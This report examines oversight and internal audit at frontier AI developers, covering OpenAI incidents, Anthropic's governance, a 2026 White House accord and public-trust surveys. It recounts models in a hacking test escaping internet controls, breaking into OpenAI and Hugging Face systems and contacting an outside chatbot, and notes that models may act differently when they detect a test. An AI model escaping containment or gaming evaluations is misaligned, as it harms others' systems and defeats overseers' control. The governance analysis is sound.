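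OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster.

Then, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had built the main model for research and did not plan to release it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

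OpenAI's own investigation suggests that the employees had identified a real gap in the company's monitoring. OpenAI had mainly monitored frontier training runs and models that staff used at work, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It concluded that the monitoring system it introduced afterwards would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

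This case supports the first step of Atkinson's argument better than most of the earlier ones. Employees asked for more checking, executives refused because of a deadline, and the kind of harm the employees feared followed. But better monitoring might not have been enough. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to models using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had enough information to ask for a halt, but misjudged how serious the activity was.

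### The safety report writer who left

In October 2026 David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic he called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

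Robinson's criticism applies however much OpenAI spends. A larger safety team would find more faults after each launch, but the company would still be learning from failures. That works well for software bugs that engineers can fix the next day, but much worse for a model that can break into other companies' computers.

OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that the researchers say the company punished them for speaking up about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, colleagues who believe the researchers may hesitate to raise safety concerns themselves.

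### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first large changes in August. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The on-call staff had no such rule in June.

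The next incident, on 20 September, tested these changes. A model in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the work stopped only after about two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. That was far faster than the response in June, but much slower than expected under the 30-minute rule, unless staff had classed the alert as less urgent. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. A review found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time, according to 凤凰网.

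OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the whole system. A model now passes through three stages. In research, it runs in a sealed environment without internet access, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Employees then use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to customers. Before each move, a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release.

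OpenAI eventually wants a safety case for each major training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. For example, OpenAI might argue that a model can't reach the internet during training, and cite how its other models fared when they tried to break out. The advantage over an ordinary test report is that reviewers can see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star", and the company was still writing the rules for them.

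OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any research job. The model's output stops within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to intervene, and it also stops if Control Room fails. Researchers no longer have to build a stop button into each program. This is an improvement, but a fast shutdown helps little if people take two hours to decide to use it.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

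OpenAI has given its overseers good access. Its monitors check everything its frontier models do in research and in staff use, so oversight doesn't depend on a developer filling in a form, as it does at Meta, or on a manager mentioning a system, as it did for the Dutch DPO. The monitors have still missed some cases of internet access, and they work better when a model writes out its reasoning.

The power to stop a model is spread across several groups:

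| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Staff who receive monitoring alerts | Pause a research job |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards, and review decisions at each stage |
| OpenAI's leadership | Accept or reject the group's recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversee these decisions and delay a release |

The advisory group can review a decision to move a model to the next stage, but apparently doesn't have to. OpenAI has not made clear who carries out the safety reviews, who can overrule them, or who can restart a job after a halt, which matters because a team behind schedule will want to restart quickly.

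In late September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. This is one sign that objections can now stop a product. But the decision came during a worldwide argument about the Hugging Face incident, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less public scrutiny.

The advisory group reports to OpenAI's leadership. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so it has some distance from people whose main concern is the next launch. It oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune (2026). Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the advisory group settles any disagreement.

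Funding and job protection are the weakest parts of OpenAI's safety oversight. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the staff or budget of its safety teams, and the same leaders who set launch dates probably control both. It also doesn't seem to have a rule against removing the head of preparedness or an advisory group member for an unwelcome finding. Meta's compliance officers have such protection only because a regulator required it.

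The law may not fill these gaps soon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, applies to models OpenAI has released but only in some cases to those it uses internally. The July break-in happened during a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Outsiders may learn more from a trial that OpenAI began in November. Four organisations that study AI systems (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. The trial is separate from the outside auditors that OpenAI has promised the White House. The trial's value will depend largely on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

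### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic, the competitor that makes Claude, has given more of this work to one person. In October 2024, it expanded the role of the Responsible Scaling Officer in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The officer makes sure the company follows the policy and sets aside enough resources for it. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Staff can report violations to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to the board.

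An anonymous channel would have given OpenAI's two employees some protection but would not have made executives accept their advice. The officer's independence is doubtful. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he helped build the models whose safeguards he had to approve.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more separate from the business. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and have the right to choose a majority of the board, so they could replace directors who neglected safety. They don't review individual models. Critics point out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

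Anthropic can also change the rules that its officer enforces. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, criticised that decision. Anthropic says its commitment to safety hasn't changed. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has also disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and attacked other systems.

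### Computing power and time

A bank's compliance office mostly needs money for staff. At an AI developer, even a well-paid overseer can do very little without chips, because testing a model means running it, often thousands of times. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

This 20% is separate from the 20% promised to Superalignment, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It may be the better commitment, because it grows automatically as the company runs more models and is used to check systems that already exist. If OpenAI cut it, some models would go unmonitored and engineers would notice, whereas nobody outside the Superalignment team had to notice when its requests for chips failed.

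A company with plenty of cash may still have to wait for chips, and until they arrive, every chip used for safety is one that product teams can't have. It therefore matters a great deal who settles disputes over chips. At OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, research executives made those decisions, and they needed chips for their own projects too.

Testing time is even harder to protect because it doesn't appear in any budget. An extra month of testing adds almost nothing to the safety team's expenses, but the company can lose its lead over a competitor in that time. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests to keep its lead. The executives who answered the two employees also cited the release date, not the cost.

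Setting fixed amounts of testing time or chips could be wasteful, because a minor update doesn't need a month of tests and a safety team may have nothing urgent to run on its reserved chips. OpenAI could instead let the safety staff, rather than the product team, decide how long a test should last, and send the board's committee a list of every request for chips or time that managers refused. In early 2026, such a list would have included the two employees' request for better monitoring.

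## The 2026 White House accord and internal audit at AI developers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement on how to check the most capable AI models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed the same day, that replaces the older term.

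The accord could give frontier AI developers an arrangement much like the one at banks, where some staff run the controls, others check them, and the board hears from both. But it leaves most of the details to the companies, including whether the staff who check the controls are real internal auditors.

### The four commitments

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign the accord.

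Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through the commitments one by one. Each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
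3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that some companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. OpenAI, for example, already had a board safety committee. The second commitment is probably the most useful addition, because developers have published a lot about testing their models and much less about who checks the testers.

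### The deadlines

The accord had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create a team of its own staff to monitor how safe its models are |
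| 31 December 2026 | Engage an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance with the accord |

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Atkinson's old office, which warned about underfunded oversight in 2019, is part of the organisation Clayton runs. But none of the task force members whom Carter and Stan name is an inspector general.

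The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because auditors compare what a company does with some standard, and the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards. The board committees may meet before the auditors have examined anything, and so mostly review plans. The commitment to hold that meeting, which is the last one, is also softer than the others. Each company "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

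The internal team's job also seems to have changed. In September it was to check whether the controls worked, but by December the White House was describing a team that would "monitor model safety", which could mean running the controls. People who monitor a model for signs of hacking can't independently judge whether their own monitoring is good enough. A company could meet the December deadline by renaming its existing monitoring staff and still have nobody to audit them.

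### What the accord leaves open

The commitments do not set a budget for the internal team or protect its head from dismissal. They also do not explicitly give the team, the auditor or the board committee the power to delay a release. Stan notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that hired a firm on 30 December to examine one control by 2028 would have met its deadline.

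The accord also has no penalty for companies that break it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Meta's auditor, for example, does not need the government's approval or have to report on a fixed schedule, though the FTC's order requires both for the company's privacy assessor.

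The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, but the auditors report to a board committee, and none of the four commitments calls for publishing the auditors' findings. The public may therefore learn little more than that each company has an auditor. No one has had time to measure whether the accord changed trust in the signatories.

Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. Developers do know their models best, but his argument fits badly with a promise to hire outside auditors. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing, citing the recent hacking incidents.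 Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and its text leaves room for turning the commitments into law later. The best argument for the accord is that legislators could learn from it. They will have a tested model to copy if the companies build working audit teams now, and will at least see how little a voluntary deadline achieves if the companies do the minimum.

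### What European and Californian rules add

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that don't sign it must show this in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

Under Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter, signatories must decide who oversees systemic risk, who is responsible for managing it, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures the board that the work is adequate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, stress that companies may choose how to provide this assurance. Internal audit is one option. Signatories must also give these people appropriate resources, including staff, money,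 information and computing power. Computing power is important because OpenAI's Superalignment team had staff but could not get enough chips. But the code gives no amounts, so "appropriate" has the same weakness as the "resources necessary" that European law promises data protection officers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out, how the company uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must tell its directors about those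 reports at least every quarter.

| | White House accord | EU code, Commitment 8 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Law |
| Internal checking | A team that checks the controls | The company decides who provides assurance | The company describes its own arrangements |
| Resources | Not specified | Must be appropriate, but no amounts | Not specified |
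| External audit | Yes, with no date for finishing | Where appropriate | Not required |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The voluntary accord is the only one of the three that clearly provides for an external auditor at every signatory, but it lacks the penalties in the binding rules.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a developer that breaks its own safety rules can also break the law. This gives directors a strong reason to find out whether staff follow the rules, but it also gives managers a reason to prefer that the findings aren't recorded.

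### Why a board might want its own auditors

Directors who don't work for the company meet only a few times a year and mostly know what executives tell them. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, applies this problem to AI. When a chief risk officer tells the board how dangerous a new model is, the head of internal audit, who doesn't answer to the executives, can tell the board how far to believe that report.

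Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities might mislead its board. The developer may not have run some of the tests. Results from a laboratory may not carry over to real use. The testers may be the people who built the model and want to release it. And a model might behave well only because it has detected the test, which testers would miss if they looked only at its behaviour.

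Internal auditors could help most with the first and third of these, by asking who chose the tests and by sitting in when staff discuss the results. Detecting a model that deceives its testers is a research problem, and Schuett says auditors could attempt it only if they had the technical skill.

He also suggests that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model shows signs of seeking power may not want to tell a manager who is keen to release it. The two OpenAI employees took their concerns about monitoring to top executives, who put the release date first. An audit chief could have taken the same concerns to the board.

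Schuett's other example is OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information. Schuett says it's hard to know what internal audit would have changed. An audit team might have given the directors better evidence, but it could not have stopped the staff revolt that followed.

### Three things to audit

Gomez and colleagues turn the general idea into a design that divides the work into three levels. They haven't tested it at a company, so their comparisons of costs and benefits are informed judgements.

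A model audit tests whether the developer's claims about a model are true. For example, auditors might check whether the filter that blocks hacking advice still works when someone tries hard to get around it. These audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are also the most expensive, can delay a release, and go out of date as soon as someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

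In a system audit, auditors examine the controls around the model, such as who can copy it, what the logs record and how quickly staff respond to an alarm. Auditors already know how to do much of this from ordinary cybersecurity work. They can find out whether the company would notice a successful attack on the filter, but not how often such attacks succeed.

In a governance audit, auditors read minutes and interview people to find out who approved a release, what they knew and whether they followed the rules. This audit is the cheapest of the three, and its results stay valid longest because companies change their committees less often than their models. But a company can keep good minutes and still have bad controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented policies for security risks but left a known weakness unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

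The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why developers need more than one kind of audit. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, so an audit of release decisions would have missed the problem. A system audit could have found it with a fairly simple check, by listing every run in which a model could use tools and looking for any that OpenAI didn't monitor.

### Who does the work, and how often

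A developer can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two.

Auditors employed by the developer know the company and can work with its secrets without taking them outside it. But outsiders may feel that the company is judging its own work. Developers would also be tempted to recruit auditors from their safety teams, and those auditors might then check controls they had helped to design. Making them wait before auditing their old work would reduce this problem.

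An outside firm can start quickly and knows how to run an audit. But it knows less about the company's systems than in-house auditors would, needs access to the company's secrets, and may also hope to sell the company consulting. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018, moved to a mixture of outside and in-house auditors, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. A young AI developer could also start with an outside firm and gradually build its own team.

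Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who is an employee and brings in specialists when needed. This seems the most sensible choice, because somebody has to remember what last year's auditors recommended and check whether the developer did it.

Deciding how often to audit is harder. Auditors in many industries review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit could therefore describe a model three releases old. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases.

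Auditing everything every quarter would solve this on paper, but each audit takes time from the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. It makes more sense to use different intervals:

- Once a year for governance and stable systems.
- Every three or six months for the riskiest areas, or after a serious incident.
- A rapid review when something unexpected happens.
- Continuous automatic checks where software can collect the evidence, for example on who has opened a model's files.

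One difficulty with automatic checks is that somebody has to audit the auditing software. Updating the audit plan takes much less work than doing more audits, because it mostly requires the audit chief's time. Gomez and colleagues think a frontier developer should at least update the plan periodically during the year, for example every quarter.

### What auditors may see

Auditors normally expect to see everything. Giving them that access at a frontier developer is dangerous, because a person who copied a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) could run it without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues sort the information by how much harm a leak could do.

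| Type | Examples | What auditors can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Plan the audits or find out who is responsible |
| Procedural | Instructions for testing and monitoring | Judge whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Find out whether staff follow the instructions |
| Technical | Weights, system logs, detailed test results | Verify claims about the model or its security |

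General auditors would read policies and minutes on ordinary company computers. Only technical specialists would see model weights or detailed attack logs, and they would work in a clean room with no outside network and no way to export data. The company would record everything they did there.

Developers have already tried milder versions of this with outsiders. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, read the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. When METR, another research organisation, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mostly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not itself inspect the most sensitive evidence.

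METR's approach protects secrets, but its conclusions can only be as reliable as the answers. Internal auditors could partly solve this by checking the answers against the original records. Where even they can't get access, Gomez and colleagues want them to say so and offer only "limited assurance", which is weaker than the "reasonable assurance" auditors normally aim for. A board that reads only the conclusion could easily miss the difference.

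### An audit of a release rule

Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any model with strong hacking ability to customers until a safety committee has approved the model's safeguards in writing. It released six such models last year, and the board wants to know whether staff followed the rule. The company and its results are invented, but the steps and several of the tests come from Gomez and colleagues.

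The audit chief starts with a scored list of risks. In Gomez and colleagues' sample list, a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing a model scores 15, and unauthorised use of an unreleased model by staff scores 8. She then works out how an attack could happen and which controls might prevent it, including the capability tests, the filters, the release decision and the monitoring of customers. She puts the release decision in this year's audit plan, which the board approves.

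Sample audits in the same paper take 80 to 100 person-days each, so a team of four would need four or five weeks. The auditors first turn the rule into questions they can answer with evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the committee approve each model before release? | Minutes and release logs | Yes, all six |
| Did customers get the version that staff had tested? | Digital fingerprints of both versions | No for one model |
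| Did the committee leave any safety concern unresolved? | Minutes, messages and interviews | Yes for one model |
| Did testers try hard enough to bring out hacking ability? | Test logs and a repeat of some tests | Yes for four, unclear for two |

An auditor who stopped after the first question would have reported that staff followed the rule perfectly.

The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's files. Changing even one of the model's weights almost certainly changes the code. For the fourth model, the two codes don't match. Interviews show that engineers trained it for two more days after the tests to make it better at programming. They thought the change was too small to mention. The extra training may not have made the model more dangerous, but nobody tested that, and the committee approved a different version from the one customers received.

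The unresolved concern is about the fifth model. A tester had asked for another week to finish a test, but the committee approved the release on condition that she finish it within a month. Five months later, nobody had given her the computing power to do it. JPMorgan's reviewers had made much the same mistake with the London Whale model.

For each problem, the auditors record how serious it is, what it could lead to, what they recommend, how managers respond, who will fix it and by when. They rate the mismatch as high risk and recommend that the release system refuse any model whose fingerprint differs from that of the tested model. The head of engineering agrees and promises to make the change by the end of March. He disputes the other finding because the tester's concern turned out to be minor. The auditors keep the finding because the committee didn't know the concern was minor when it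 approved the release, and they record his objection beside it.

The directors read in a two-page report that the committee approved every release, but that one approval covered the wrong version and nobody enforced a condition attached to another. In the same report, the auditors give only limited assurance about the tests on two models. The directors can then ask the chief executive why the tester got no computing power. In April the auditors return and try to release a dummy model with the wrong fingerprint. If the system allows the release, the finding stays open despite the new written policy.

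The audit did not prevent either release, because internal auditors don't approve launches. It also can't show that the release rule is good enough, so a company with a weak rule could get an excellent report.

### Friction, capture and scarce expertise

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practice.

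Friction is a serious objection to frequent model audits, since they need scarce specialists and can delay a launch while competitors go ahead. The objection is weak for the audit in the example, because most of the records already existed, and being unable to find out within five weeks which version the company released would be a more serious problem than the friction of an audit.

Capture worries me less as a matter of bribery than of ordinary dependence.

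The audit chief works in the same building as the executives, needs their cooperation every day and may hope for another job in the company. If she is paid in shares, a report that delays a big release costs her money. The usual protections are that the board hires her, sets her pay and alone can dismiss her. A developer could also leave shares out of her pay.

Even these protections depend on the board. Gomez and colleagues, summarising Schuett, mention that it is difficult to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If the founder can replace the directors an auditor reports to, the auditor is only as independent as they are. The accord requires an independent board committee, which helps provided its members are willing to disagree with the chief executive.

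A shortage of experts may be the hardest limit to overcome. Safety teams, product teams and outside evaluators also want the people who can tell whether a hacking test was thorough. Moving ten of them into internal audit could weaken the tests they would then audit. A developer can avoid part of this problem by starting with governance and system audits, which need fewer AI specialists, and borrowing outside experts for the rest.

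The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits, and one that found internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Well-run companies may simply have better auditors, so these associations are weak evidence that audits caused the improvements. Auditors have also studied fraud and weak passwords for decades, whereas there is no settled standard yet for a safe frontier model. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' wider governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. This gap makes a trial of internal audit worthwhile, but it also means there are no results from developers to judge it by.

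### Who counts as an external auditor

The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" but doesn't define either term. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap. One company could keep the promise through a thorough examination, while another could do so by hiring a friendly firm that looks at very little. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. She also suggests accreditation where appropriate, meaning that an outside body confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial.

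Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it customers and keep out competitors. Fortune discloses this. Her description of the gap is still correct, and anyone can confirm it by reading two pages. Her commercial interest matters more in judging the remedy, because an accreditation rule that suited established assurance firms might exclude research groups that know far more about models.

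METR, for example, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Schuett notes that it sees itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. Its staff might be the best people to judge whether a hacking test was thorough, but an accounting or security firm would probably be better at tracing approvals, sampling records and resisting a client who wants a softer report. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

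Some assurance firms already combine the two. Desai points to a joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests that the auditors repeat every quarter. Both organisations gain if developers buy it. Quarterly tests of a customer service agent may also be of little use for a model that can break into other companies' networks.

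A stricter definition should probably depend on the work. For the release rule, a developer could hire an audit firm to check the approvals and a research group to repeat the hacking tests, and bar both from auditing anything they helped build. It could also publish their names, what each examined, what they could not see, and how much other business they do with the developer. None of this would reveal secrets about the model, and developers could do it by 31 December without waiting for a law.

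## What surveys and experiments show about oversight and trust

The White House hoped its accord with AI developers would ease Americans' fears, which assumes that people trust AI more when they know somebody checks it. Researchers have studied this assumption with surveys and experiments about laws, labels, standards and explanations. The main studies don't vary the budget of an internal oversight office, so they test Atkinson's prediction about underfunded oversight only indirectly.

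### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the company with the hiring tool wants to know whether an internal audit would make applicants trust the tool more.

Asking applicants directly would show what they approve of, but people are poor at predicting their own reactions, and hardly anyone will say that an audit would make them trust a tool less.

A survey could also ask applicants whether they think the company checks the tool and whether they trust the tool. If those who think it is checked also tend to trust it, that correlation can't show which belief came first, or whether something else, such as a general liking for technology, produced both.

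In an experiment, a company would tell a randomly chosen half of its applicants that auditors had checked its AI tool. The two halves should otherwise be alike, so a difference in trust probably comes from hearing about the audit. But most such experiments describe an invented company or system, and participants risk nothing by rating it highly.

The strongest evidence of trust comes from what people do when they have something at stake. A company could, for example, let applicants choose between an AI tool and a human reviewer, and test whether telling them that the tool has been audited changes their choice. This would measure their trust in the tool, but not whether the tool deserves it.

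### What people say would raise their trust

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In one set of questions, they asked whether people would be "more willing to trust" an AI system if it had certain safeguards.

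| Safeguard | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Somebody monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff in responsible use | 84% |
| A person can correct or override the system | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
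| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

On average 83% agreed, and at least 69% did in every country. Like the physicians' answers about what would build their trust, these answers are only predictions, which are much weaker evidence than a measured increase in trust. They don't show that assurance mechanisms "enhance trust in AI systems", although the researchers claim this in their heading for the results.

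One reason for doubt is that the first seven shares are within four points of each other. People who approve of everything almost equally are probably expressing a general wish for care, so their answers are weak evidence of what any one safeguard would do. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up, and a safeguard that delayed a service or raised its price might have been less popular.

The questions also rest on the assumption that people will know about the safeguard. But in the same survey, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, and an internal audit team is even less visible than a law.

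In the 17 countries that the researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who wanted such assurances rose from 72% to 80%. The researchers link this rise to growing concern about the risks of AI. If they are right, the rising demand for oversight partly reflects worry and does not prove that oversight works.

KPMG, which sells audit and assurance services, paid for part of the study, though the university team ran it independently. Third-party assurance came last among the eight safeguards, a result that does little to promote KPMG's business. Some respondents may not have known what it means for a third party to "assure" a system. The eight safeguards did not include an internal audit team, a compliance office or an ethics board.

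### Whom people would trust to oversee AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of the research organisation RAND, reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025, weighted to match the US population. Respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems on a ten-point scale, and 78% chose six or higher, including 48% who chose ten.

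Respondents then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose some form of oversight, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

The paper treats "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who chose it could just as well have distrusted all the choices. The question's wording is a bigger problem because it doesn't separate operating a system from overseeing it. Someone who wanted a company to run a model and a government agency to inspect it couldn't say so.

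For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, the odds that they chose a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, other things being equal, while the odds that they chose private firms fell by about 9%. The people who most want AI checked therefore seem the least willing to leave it to companies, so a company's own audit team may not reassure them.

Respondents in two other US polls also favoured outsiders over industry. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), they preferred scientific organisations and government regulators to AI companies when asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that people trust independent experts and nonprofits more than government or industry. Both organisations try to influence AI policy, so their choice of questions deserves some caution.

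Many Americans want companies to have a role in making AI rules. In a Gallup poll, 97% wanted rules for AI safety and security, 54% thought the US government should make rules for AI companies, and about as many thought the companies should work together on a shared set of rules. People also sometimes trust companies more than governments. In the advanced economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 64% had at least moderate confidence in large technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 58% for their own government. Confidence in universities was much higher than in either.

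### People who believe in the safeguards also trust AI

The same global survey found a strong correlation between trusting AI and thinking that current rules and safeguards are adequate. The correlation was 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in one answer statistically account for about 45% of the differences in the other.

The researchers also built a statistical model to compare four possible influences on trust. It gives each one a weight, and a larger weight means a stronger link to trust.

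| Possible influence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Belief that safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the organisations using AI | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

They call the first of these the strongest driver of trust, but their data can't show that it drives trust. They surveyed each person only once, and their model assumes that beliefs about safeguards affect trust. Trust could easily affect those beliefs instead. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year without trouble may suppose that the rules are fine.

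The questions about safeguards and trust also overlap. One of the four on safeguards asked whether there were enough to make the person "feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is very close to asking whether they trust it. Income could also affect answers to both sets of questions. Of the people with high incomes, 69% thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, and the high-income group was also about twice as likely to trust AI.

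Although 83% of people knew of no AI rules in their country, 43% considered the safeguards adequate, so many of the favourable answers can't have come from knowledge of a particular law. They may reflect a general faith in institutions, which an oversight office would find hard to create.

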